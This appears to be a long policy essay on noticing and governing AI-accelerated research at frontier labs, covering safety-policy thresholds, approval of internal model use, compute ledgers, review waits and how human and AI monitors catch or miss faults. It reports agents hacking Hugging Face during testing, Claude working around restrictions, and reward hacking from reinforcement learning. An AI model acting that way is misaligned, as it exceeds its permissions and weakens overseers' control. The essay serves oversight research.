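The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

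Part of the rise might also be a single jump, which matters for forecasting because a jump needn't happen again. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at the first Mythos model and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. The steeper slope is still a sizeable acceleration.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant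 contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

The published figures alone do not establish that the pace of progress had doubled. If progress were only 1.1 times as fast as before, there would be almost no speedup to explain. METR's conclusion relies heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Even so, a company in Anthropic's position would have had good reason to act as if a takeoff had started, because the central estimate was close to a doubling and the most knowledgeable outsiders thought AI was the main cause.

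### The thresholds companies have set

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards each level of AI capability requires. The part useful for detecting a takeoff is the trigger, a measurable condition, agreed beforehand, under which the company must take a stated action.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the rate of progress and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

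Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold at the doubled rate. Anthropic must compare the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

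Anthropic's planned response is mainly preparation and disclosure. It would complete ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, step up internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. Under the policy, crossing the threshold is not automatically a reason to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

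The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then have stronger security controls in place. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

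The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One covers a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the other covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms. The framework links these levels to recommended security measures and to a safety review before large-scale use, including use inside the company. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed.

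OpenAI's Critical level has the strongest consequence, but its speed test would be met very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would already have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's first level could apply much earlier, but reasonable people could disagree for months about what "substantially" means.

### How Anthropic's threshold fared in 2026

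In February, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to make this argument. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticizes the survey mainly because its lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher option. Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify their answers, and four then moved to the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly,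 and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". Anthropic also introduced the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, but progress could accelerate dramatically before that. AI might run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without a credible report that it had automated a field of research.

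Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February of that year, then rewrote the threshold in April and again in July. The July change clarified that it does not count as a dramatic acceleration if AI doubles the pace of research but other sources of progress decline enough to leave the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic's reason was that nothing in such a trend suggests progress will speed up further. This is sensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold.

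The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

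METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which an overseer most needed to know about.

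In early November, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it filed a second amendment declaring the threshold met. The company said it had reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not from the observed performance of existing ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research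 is heading.

Anthropic declared the threshold met 118 days after the date at which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. It is unclear from the declaration whether Anthropic thinks an observed doubling has happened.

### Why a company might notice too late

Anthropic's threshold is more precise than most, but it still left a lot of room for argument because it depends on an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so an executive could find a defensible way to report a number on whichever side of 2 they preferred.

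Companies can also change the wording of their rules. If a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects its developer to rewrite the line or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss, and he credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly sound release decisions so far. But he argues that loosening a rule should require much stronger justification when a model is about to cross the line it sets.

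The people who decide whether a takeoff has started usually gain by waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making automated AI research the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An executive who believes that will find it easy to ask for one more month of data. Anthropic's November declaration is evidence against the view that companies will always delay, because it came early, based on a forecast, while METR's published evidence was still ambiguous. But the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, and investors may like hearing that a company's models are speeding up its research. A harder test would be whether Anthropic would make the same declaration if doing so halted its most important training run.

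Honest measurement can also be late, because an estimate of pace is an average over some past period. In the earlier worked case, r is 1.5, parallel work is perfect and software takes four months to double the first time. The pace of software progress reaches twice its starting value after 9.7 months. A company that averages its pace over the previous 12 months will not see that increase until about month 14.5, when the true pace is already four times the starting one. Software completes its tenth doubling three months later.

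Quarterly reporting adds to the delay. The table gives the factor by which software has improved since the data were collected. The first two results columns use the fast case, and the last uses the slower case, in which AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work (p = 0.3).

| When the company collects the data | 1 month later, p = 1 | 3 months later, p = 1 | 3 months later, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
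| At the start | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| After three doublings | 1.4 times | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| After six doublings | 2 times | 18 times | 2.2 times |

A quarterly report stays usable throughout the slow case. In the fast case, it is tolerable at first but nearly worthless after six doublings, when the software it describes would be one-eighteenth as efficient as what the company was running by the end of the quarter. During a 118-day delay that began when the pace had just doubled, software would become more than four times as efficient.

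Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, with data up to 30 days old. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30-day deadline helps, but in the fast case a full doubling takes only 30 days by month 14.5.

A company can avoid some of this by scheduling measurements according to progress instead of the calendar. Anthropic used to do this in part. Its October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements following the main training run. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The same trade-off would be much worse in a takeoff, so a company would need to run quick automatic measurements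 on every new internal model and save thorough assessments for when the results change.

### Writing a better trigger

The first choice is whether the trigger depends on observed progress or on a forecast. An observed trigger is harder to dispute, but it comes late for the reasons above. A forecast can give months of warning, but it can be wrong or biased toward what the forecaster's employer wants. Anthropic's "observe or expect" allows either, and the forecast changed first. The two triggers could reasonably require different responses. A forecast that progress will double within six months could oblige the company to start building safeguards and brief its board, so little effort is wasted if the forecast is wrong. An observed doubling could oblige it to take more disruptive steps, such as restricting how it uses its newest model. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds,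 with less demanding responses, may be sensible.

A company that uses forecasts as a trigger also needs to keep a record of them. If it writes down each quarter what it expects its index to show in three and six months, its board can later check whether the forecasts have been consistently too low. They would probably be too low in a takeoff, because people tend to extend the recent trend in a straight line.

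The number of indicators also matters. Suppose a company has three indicators with independent errors, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real onset in a given quarter and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Rule | Detects a real onset | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. Requiring all three indicators to agree roughly halves the chance of noticing in time, while acting on any single one would produce about one false alarm a year, and people might stop taking the alarms seriously. Requiring two of the three to agree is a good compromise if the indicators are independent. An index and a time horizon are not independent if both depend on similar tasks and saturate together. A better set would be algorithmic efficiency, an index that includes unreleased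 models, and the share of research that AI leads. The company would use staff surveys only to explain these three indicators.

Attributing a doubling to AI should require less proof, because AI's role is the hardest thing to establish. METR's 80% figure, for example, is substantially uncertain. A company that waited for proof could wait through most of a takeoff. Anthropic requires only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible, which seems right. A company could go further and presume that AI caused any doubling unless its staff can show that extra compute or hiring explains it.

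The company must also decide who declares that the condition has been met. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer interprets the policy, and that officer and the chief executive make the final determination on each risk report. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder. Both decision-makers understand the evidence, but they also have a great deal to lose from an inconvenient answer. Anthropic has a better rule for a smaller question. Under its policy, a public risk report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) judges that it is. Applying the same rule to the research-automation threshold would prevent any single person from delaying the declaration, but only if all of them saw the same unredacted figures at the same time.

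Finally, the trigger should cover missing data. Tests saturate, and staff may be too busy to run the comparison that would have shown an acceleration. If a measurement is more than a month late, or if the company no longer has a test that its newest model can fail, the company should treat the condition as met until someone produces the figure.

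## Deciding which new models may be used inside the company, and for what

Once a company notices that its research is accelerating, the decision that most affects the pace is whether its newest model may help build the next one. Release rules mostly miss this decision. A release review covers what customers and criminals could do with a model, and it happens when the company wants to sell access. By then the company may have used the model for research for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to Stix and colleagues. In the last six months of the 17.5-month case, software doubles six times, so a release review on that schedule would examine a model that the company had already replaced several times.

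Some models never get a release review. Anthropic's researchers were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily in August to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had no plans to release it. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of all new frontier models, as Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports. A pause like this keeps powerful models away from people who might misuse them, but it doesn't by itself slow the feedback loop. It could even speed the loop up if the company gave its AI researchers the chips this freed up.

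### The system, its users and its work

When a company approves a model for internal use, it combines several decisions that it could make separately. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between the system, privileged access to it and its privileged application.

A system consists of a model, its safeguards and everything the model can access. The internal version may be quite different from the one customers get. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal system might also have permission to read, change and run the company's code. In the extreme case, it could alter its own training or the tools people use to monitor it. The company would learn little about what this system could do by testing the customer version.

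Privileged access is permission to use the system before outsiders can. The company might give it to all staff, a few teams, a handful of executives or other AI systems.
Limiting access to a small group makes misuse less likely, but also makes it less likely that someone will notice a problem and object. Contractors are easy to overlook. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran contractor chats for eleven months without the bioweapon filters it applied to the public.

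Privileged application is the work the system does. The system might answer a researcher's questions, produce results that a person uses to choose the next step, or run whole projects on its own. Letting a model summarise papers might be safe enough, while letting the same model change its successor's training code without supervision would be far too risky.

### An approval procedure

The table shows one way to separate these decisions. It adapts proposals from Stix and colleagues for an internal deployment team and a board to oversee it. Who should sign is a matter of judgement, and a small company might have to combine some of the roles.

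| Decision | Who signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Head of safety testing and an executive who did not oversee the training | Tests of the model's abilities and of covert misbehaviour |
| First users | Deployment team | A list of users with a purpose for each |
| Research on future models | Officer responsible for the safety policy and a second signer from outside research; the board gets notice the same day | A written argument that the model is unlikely to sabotage the work, and a plan for human review |
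| Each wider stage | The same officer and second signer | Incidents, logs and computing power used in the previous stage |
| Use after an update | Deployment team, or the officer and second signer if the gain is large | Repeated tests, compared with the last approved version |
| Withdrawal | Any one person on a published list | Reasonable suspicion |

The assessment must come before staff use any version of the model for real work, including an unfinished one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was widely used internally during the later stages of its development. A rule that took effect only when training ended would have missed this use. Stix and colleagues want the assessment to include tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers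 did not intend. They also want the company, before internal use, to write a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

A company could reasonably loosen this rule to let testers start early, since staff can't test a model without running it and often learn more from ordinary work than from formal tests. But testing needs a signature too, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. Models that are weaker than an approved one on every relevant test could go through with a single signature, which would leave reviewers more time for the models that need closer review.

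The deployment team should prefer a small group of first users with mixed jobs. Ten engineers from the team that trained the model would probably find its bugs, but they also have the most to gain from calling it ready. The group should always include someone from the safety team. It should never consist only of executives, because then nobody else would know what the model could do. The list of approved users also has to cover AI systems that can call the new model. Otherwise, an approved agent could give work to an unapproved one.

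In a takeoff, the most important decision is whether a new model may be used for research on future models. A company might want to exempt safety research from restrictions, because safety researchers will struggle to keep up if they have to use weaker models than everyone else. But safety and capability research share a lot of code and equipment, so an agent that repairs a monitoring tool might also make training runs faster. The signers could therefore approve projects instead of teams, and ask whether each project's results would make the next model more capable.

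The signers also need evidence that doesn't depend on the model they are judging. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review is useful as a second opinion, but it shouldn't replace a human signature.

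The company can then widen use in stages. For example, it might start by giving the model 1% of research computing power and letting it work for an hour without human steering, then allow 10% and a full day. Small stages limit the damage from a bad model, but some failures appear only on long tasks or when many copies work together, so a month at the smallest stage might prove very little. It would be better to end each stage after a set amount of work than after a set number of days. Agents that think 30 times as fast as people could do a month's work in a day, so counting days would understate how much of the model's work reviewers had seen.

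Updates are the easiest way to bypass the procedure. Stix and colleagues note that staff may train their own variants of a model, which are hard to track. Small improvements also add up. Four updates that each make the software 19% more efficient double its efficiency, though none looks like a new model. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a full assessment, rather than the previous one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark results at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Late in a fast takeoff, 90 days would be too long, for the same reason that quarterly reporting would be too slow.

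Suspending a model should require much less evidence than approving one, because a wrong suspension usually delays work by a few days and a wrong approval might do far more harm. One person should be able to suspend a model, but restoring it should require the same signatures as the original approval. If people suspended models for trivial reasons, the board could shorten the list of those allowed to do so, but it would be hard to add anyone back in the middle of a crisis. The company also has to keep the previous model ready for use. Otherwise a suspension would stop most of its work, and managers would resist it even when they too suspected a problem with the model.

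Problems will keep turning up after a model is approved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that it should not have. The known cases had minimal effects, and a company could reasonably respond to similar ones by narrowing what the model may do. For anything worse, the company would also need to find the code and training data the model had already produced, which it can do only if it has recorded which work went into which successor model.

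### Accounting for computing power

A company might approve a model for one project without knowing that the model is also working on another. Clymer and colleagues address this in recommendations that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They set out two thresholds and, for each, two safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching it.

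Threshold One is the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Before reaching it, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they believe those systems are safe. They should also have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs.

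Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a current frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before that point, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

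The leading companies may already have passed Threshold One. If AI makes staff k times as productive, giving it up would reduce output by a share of 1 − 1/k. At k = 2 the company would lose half its output, about the most it could lose by laying off half its researchers. The fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll would imply a loss of 75%, and the lowest figure in METR's May survey, 1.4 times as much value, would imply 29%. These are staff estimates with the weaknesses described earlier, but they make it risky to assume that the threshold is years away. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

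A company could account for its computing power by keeping a ledger that records each job's owner, purpose, budget and model. Someone outside the research department would compare the total with the metered use of the chips. Even small discrepancies would matter. If a company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, an unexplained 1% would be equivalent to 200,000 researchers.

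Requiring a person to approve every computing job would hold up thousands of harmless experiments. The company could log small jobs and require approval only for large ones, but it would also need to cap each project's total computing use, because many small jobs can add up to a large one. The ledger of jobs would show only the purpose someone entered for each, which might be false. It would still help guard against misuse by people as well as AI agents, because an executive running a secret project would have to hide the chips it used.

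### What developers do now and what they leave unsaid

Anthropic publishes the most about its internal use of models. Its August *Risk Report* has sections on how it reviews models before internal deployment, and on monitoring, code review and model isolation. Under the company's policy, the responsible scaling officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions. Each risk report must also assess whether decisions made since the last report to use riskier models internally still seem reasonable. This is a good rule because it makes the signers revisit their decisions after seeing what happened.

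The weak point is timing. The 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model starts when Anthropic determines the model is riskier, not when staff first use it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report before they share it with the board and the trust. The board and the trust must also approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

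Anthropic also asks more of the industry than it promises to do alone. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, a developer should have an internal usage policy that even its chief executive can't easily get around. In November, Anthropic declared that this threshold had been met, but its policy doesn't unconditionally commit it to following the industry-wide recommendations.

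Less is public about OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues quote its disclosure that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Outsiders can therefore tell that the model worked on its own line of products, but not how long the agent ran without a person steering it or whether an expert reviewed its changes. Google DeepMind's framework, as described earlier, provides for a safety review before large-scale internal use.

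Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose, including which uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The list also includes how much of the computing used to run models internally goes to those used for sensitive work. Laws in California and the EU's code of practice address internal use but don't specify these details. Some of this information could help competitors or attackers, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the rest to regulators or trusted reviewers.

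They also define an internal deployment by the work a model does, which is a better basis for a company's rules than whether the public has access. A model that customers can use may also write the training code for its successor, and a rule limited to unreleased models would stop covering that work at launch.

A signer needs more than the company's own description of its safeguards, even if that description is honest. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A signer who had relied on Anthropic's account of those systems would have overestimated them, though it is encouraging that the company let him test them.

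### What a wait would cost

Every review takes time that the company could have spent on research with its better model. In the 17.5-month case, a 14-day review before each of the ten doublings adds 140 days if all research stops during the reviews. The tenth doubling takes 15 days, about as long as its review.

Research wouldn't have to stop, though, because the newest approved model could continue the work while people reviewed its successor. If the approved model is half as efficient, it does seven days of the new model's work in 14 days, so the ten reviews delay research by 70 days instead of 140. The table assumes one new model per doubling. With the longer waits, the company finishes models faster than reviewers clear them, so late in the takeoff it sometimes has to work with a model two generations old.

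| Wait before each doubling | Ten doublings, research stops | Ten doublings, approved model carries on | Last three, approved model carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 months | 17.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 14 days | 22.1 months | 19.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 60 days | 37.2 months | 26.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 90 days | 47.0 months | 30.7 months | 5.3 months |

A fixed wait has the largest proportional effect at the end of a takeoff, when people are least able to keep up. It sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so the development loop can't keep getting shorter.

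Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a wait on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it later.

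Fourteen days is long enough for a short safety review or an emergency board meeting. By the earlier estimate, an incident report followed by official action takes two to eight weeks, so about 60 days is the shortest wait that would reliably give a government time to respond. Neither wait does much good if nobody is assigned to examine the model. Waiting doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so Amodei's wait should be the minimum length of a review that can end in refusal.

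Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain, and these milestones cover a different stretch of progress from the ten doublings in the table. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company could argue that none of its small updates had significantly greater capabilities, and so might never have to wait.

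The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system nobody can stop, so a 14-day wait for each would delay that system by 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If the previous model continued the work at half the speed, the delay would be only 42 days. His larger objection is that the offer shouldn't be compared with going at full speed, because Anthropic could also abandon the project.

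### Competitors and how to spend a lead

The usual defence of short waits is that a company can't slow its competitors by slowing itself. Suppose a rival is three months behind on the same path and never waits. If the company stopped all research during each 14-day review, it would lose its lead during the seventh. If its approved model continued the research during reviews, the company would still be about three weeks ahead after ten of them. With 60-day reviews, it would lose its lead during the fourth, even if the approved model kept working.

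Anthropic has already changed its rules because of this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

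But a lead is useful for safety only if the company is willing to give up some of it. Anthropic accepts this in principle by promising to delay development when it is clearly ahead, but the promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also requires clear evidence of that lead, which is hard to get when competitors keep their best models to themselves, so a company can always assume its rivals are close.

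In November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks his estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its lead. Moving the staff may matter more, because they can use the time to make the next model safer.

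Building a lead in order to use it later also has a drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race. Amodei replies in effect that good practices spread too, because companies compete for staff who care about them. But he concedes that a company that isn't in front can also spread good practices to some extent, which weakens the case for leading whatever the consequences.

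A board could settle part of this beforehand by deciding how much of the company's estimated lead to give up for reviews. If the lead is three months and each 14-day review shortens it by seven days, giving up half the lead would allow six reviews. The company could keep early reviews short, mainly as practice, and save the longer ones for the last few doublings, when a two-week delay can give people time to examine a model before it has built its replacement.

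## Reviewing research that moves faster than people can read

Delaying a new model gives people time to examine it, but they also have to examine the research that produced it. Late in a takeoff, AI systems would make most research decisions, such as which experiments to run, what data to add and which changes to the training code to keep. The safety team would have to understand how the company trained and tested each model, choose which decisions a person must check, get enough AI labour and computing power for safety work, and stop anything that looked dangerous.

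For each model, the team needs a record of the tasks it practised on, what earned a reward, and which AI systems changed the training code, because test results alone won't show why the model behaves as it does. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and gets a reward for success, so a badly designed task can reward cheating. A team that examined only the finished model might find the cheating but miss the task that caused it, and the next model would then practise on the same task.

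### How much people can read

Suppose a company has 40 reviewers who can each check 25 decisions a week, or 1,000 in total. If its AI researchers make 2,000 decisions a week that deserve a check, the reviewers can check half of them. If they make 20,000, the reviewers can check 5%, and the company would need 400 reviewers to check half.

At that rate a reviewer has about an hour and a half per decision. That is long enough to read a code change, but often too short to repeat the experiment behind it. If a proper check took a full day, the 40 reviewers would cover 1% of the 20,000.

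These figures are invented, but 20,000 isn't unrealistically high. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). If each agent made one important decision a week, the total would exceed 20,000.

Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because new ones need time to learn the work. Chan and colleagues also warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in it.

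### Sampling, ranking, AI reviewers and slower work

The table compares four remedies and includes a scenario in which AI reviewers perform badly. In this example, 20 of the 20,000 weekly decisions contain a serious fault, and people recognise every fault they read. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Remedy | What people read each week | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 decisions | 1 of 20 |
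| Ranking that puts 80% of the faults in the top 1,000 | The top 1,000 | 16 of 20 |
| AI reviewers that catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound decisions | 1,000 of 1,017 flagged decisions | About 18 of 20 |
| AI reviewers with the same false-alarm rate that catch only half the faults | 1,000 of 1,009 flagged decisions | About 10 of 20 |
| Slowing research to 2,000 decisions a week | Half of all decisions | 10 of 20, over ten weeks |

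Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults but much better at finding habits. If reviewers check a random 5% of the AI researchers' decisions, about 1,000 a week, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 faulty decisions, and a 5% chance if there is only one. If the AI researchers cut the same corner in 1% of their decisions, the reviewers would see about ten cases a week. An AI system also can't avoid a random check by making its work look unremarkable, so a company should keep some random checks whatever else it does.

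With a ranking, reviewers can focus on the decisions that could do the most damage. Changes to a future model's rewards, to the monitoring tools or to an agent's permissions would be near the top, because a fault there could affect a lot of later work. But the company may misjudge what is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs of its best models, which it considered its riskiest work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which fell into neither category. Reviewers could guard against this kind of mistake by using 700 of their checks on the top-ranked decisions and 300 on random ones from the rest. If the random checks kept turning up serious faults, the company would know that its ranking was wrong.

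AI reviewers are the only remedy in the table that could read everything without slowing the research much, and companies already use them. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, which is a lot of chips but affordable.

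False alarms are the harder problem. In the table's first AI case, people spend nearly all their time on flags that turn out to be harmless. If the number of decisions rose tenfold again, to 200,000, the same AI reviewers would raise about 10,000 flags a week, and people could read only a tenth of them. For people to keep up, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about as fast as the volume of research grew.

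There is little evidence on how well AI systems judge research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares human experts' criticisms of two projects done by AI agents with the agents' own final reviews. In one project, the expert objected that the agents had generalised too far from limited experiments, and the agents made much the same point in their review about one of their negative results. In the other, the expert couldn't see why what the agents had studied mattered. The agents made a related but milder criticism in their review, that they had shown how to measure it without any clear gain in control. Two projects can't establish much, but they suggest that a company should ask for such reviews and read them.

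### Reviewers with the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, 10% get past both, and adding more copies doesn't reduce that.

The summer's incidents suggest that shared mistakes are a serious risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists "motivated reasoning" among the causes of its incidents. Nolan explains that Claude Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. A reviewer built from the same model might find the same excuse convincing. Agents can also influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face by noting that its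 peers were doing it.

A company could use a model from another developer as a reviewer, or an older model that it has studied for longer. An older model would probably share fewer of the new one's faults, but it might also fail to understand the work, and it would fall further behind with each generation. Reviewers should also work without seeing each other's verdicts, so that one model's mistake doesn't affect the others' verdicts.

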